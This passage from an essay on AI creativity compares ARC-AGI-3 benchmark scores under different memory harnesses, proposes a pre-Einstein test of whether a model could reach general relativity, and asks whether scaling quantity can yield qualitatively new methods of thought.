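The human baseline comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs 100 actions where that player needed 10 gets 1%, not 10%. A model could therefore score 63% even after solving every level, if it used about 26% more actions than the human each time.

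Scores rose quickly over the following six months:

| Model | Official score | Score with the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, found the 7.8% terribly low for games that ordinary people can solve, but astonishingly high compared with GPT-5.5's score. He noted that models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. Astra came close to doing so in September.

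The right-hand column concerns the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. GPT-5.6 Sol's official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to start its thinking over each time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported results from a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. The 38.3% score is almost five times 7.8%, rather than the triple given in the title, so those two figures may not be directly comparable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that developers may use general settings open to all their customers, but not a harness built for the benchmark.

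When Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize therefore tested it both ways. Astra scored 62.7% under the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. It scored 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter score is probably closer to what Astra can do in ordinary use.

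The gap between the two harnesses is relevant to step 4. Both ran the same model with the same parameters, and the main difference was how much of its earlier thinking the model could keep. The defender lists memory as a mere quantity, yet more of it turned a mediocre player into an almost perfect one. A person who could remember only a few notes between moves would improve in the same way if they could remember more.

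The way the models played also changed. In the spring, Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a confident but wrong theory of a game, while GPT-5.5 could find the right idea without acting on it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game about reflections in which GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but kept considering whether it was playing Tetris, Frogger or Pong. In July, Opus 5 wrote equations for the reflections. Astra went further and turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, with its own shorthand for tracking positions and planning moves. If the first models were guessing and the later ones were building theories, the improvement looks like a change in method. In Boden's terms, though, these theories were new only to the model, since the games' designers already knew the rules.

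Another possible explanation is that Anthropic trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles, since it developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it did on ARC-AGI-3. When a game combined its rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same type, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. Testing Astra on Witness would be useful.

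Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not show that a machine learns as efficiently as a person in Chollet's sense. The score counts actions in the game but not the computation behind each action, or the vast amount of text and practice in the model's training. The test also cannot show that a machine thinks in a better way than people, because people solve every game and a model gets no extra credit for outperforming them. The results are strong evidence against the claim that AI can only apply rules it already has, but they don't show whether it can find ideas that people lack.

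### Tests for a new idea

As a more ambitious test, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on what people knew before Einstein published general relativity and seeing whether it arrives at the theory.

General relativity is a good choice because more of the old method had already failed. Early in the nineteenth century astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. In the 1840s they used Newton's theory to calculate where an unseen planet must be, and found Neptune. Mercury's orbit was also slightly wrong, so they looked for another unseen planet near the Sun. There wasn't one. The orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and no amount of further searching explained why. In Einstein's theory, the extra turn in each orbit is

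$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 A\,(1-e^2)}$$

where *M* is the mass of the Sun, *c* is the speed of light, *A* is half the length of the orbit and *e* measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury this is about 0.1 arcseconds. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which gives the missing 43. A model in this test could check its theory in the same way, using a number from its own training text.

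The test would still be difficult to run fairly. A single mislabelled document or modern footnote could reveal the answer. Much less text survives from before 1915 than modern models train on, so a failure might only mean that the model was weak in general. The people running the test also know the answer, and asking whether gravity could be a property of space would supply half of it. If the model wrote 10,000 theories and a physicist picked out the one that matched Einstein's, the model would not have shown that it could identify the right theory itself.

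Success would show that a machine can move from one set of concepts to another, even when people regard that move as a triumph of human thought. This would refute the strictest form of step 4, but it would not show that AI can surpass people, because a person made that move first.

Researchers have carried out a much easier version with known equations. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program without neural networks that rediscovers real differential equations from sparse and noisy measurements. But a program that searches for equations has the concept of an equation built in, and choosing which terms to include is closer to what Samuel's checkers program did than to what Einstein did. The same paper describes a planned successor to ARC-AGI-3 as a test of open-ended innovation.

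The definition of a qualitative gain suggests a more general test of whether a new method is better in kind. We can give the old method a thousand or a million times the resources and see whether it catches up. This is practical in chess and Go, where it shows that better judgement beats speed. We cannot run the test on the proofs of 2026, because nobody can give human mathematicians another thousand years. Witten's remark about ten Balabans is in effect an informal guess that the old methods would have caught up on Yang–Mills. OpenAI's proof of local smoothing might do better on the test if its auxiliary equation is as new as the company says.

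Someone also has to recognise which ideas are new, and current models do this badly. Boden had expected judging the value of ideas to be the hard part. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that the company credits the model with solving two open problems in theoretical physics. But in an exercise with teams of biologists, Anthropic found the same model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overrated small variations on existing work, according to the company's safety report, quoted in Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

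Others judge the model by the range of tasks it can do. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" that. Asked to start a business, the model screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. The amount of work is impressive, but most of it is reading that a patient person could do, so a defender of step 4 can accept this result without giving up the step.

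### Whether quantity can turn into quality

Learning connects the two kinds of growth, which step 4 treats as separate when it assumes that a machine can have unlimited amounts of one without ever gaining the other. A Go program that uses a million-fold speed-up to search can look two or three moves further ahead, but if it uses the speed-up to play more training games, it can learn to judge positions better and then needs less search. AlphaGo Zero's judgement came from 29 million games, and nothing else could explain the change from random play. With enough computing power, the models trained on Rule 54 likewise seem to have switched from using a stock of patterns to using the rule itself.

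Evolution may have done something like this with the human brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Much of the difference between people and other apes may therefore come from having more of the same tissue, although language and culture must also account for a large part of it. Vinge's dog is not a counterexample, because he imagined speeding up its mind without enlarging its brain.

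But more knowledge or practice does not always produce a better kind of thinking. Samuel's program could have played checkers forever without inventing a new term for its evaluation function, more ordinary games did not teach KataGo to handle rings of stones, and the language models that outplayed the chess players they imitated showed no sign of a new idea. More knowledge or practice seems to produce a new method only if the system can represent that method, its attempts sometimes come near it, and the evaluator rewards it for getting closer.

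If people fail to provide any one of these conditions, their choices do limit the machine. A defender could reasonably argue this field by field, and the argument would be strongest in fields where nobody knows how to score a good idea. But it would apply only to particular designs. A machine with a large enough network, varied enough experience and a sound evaluator might gain new concepts by doing more of what it already does, which is the one thing step 4 freely allows.
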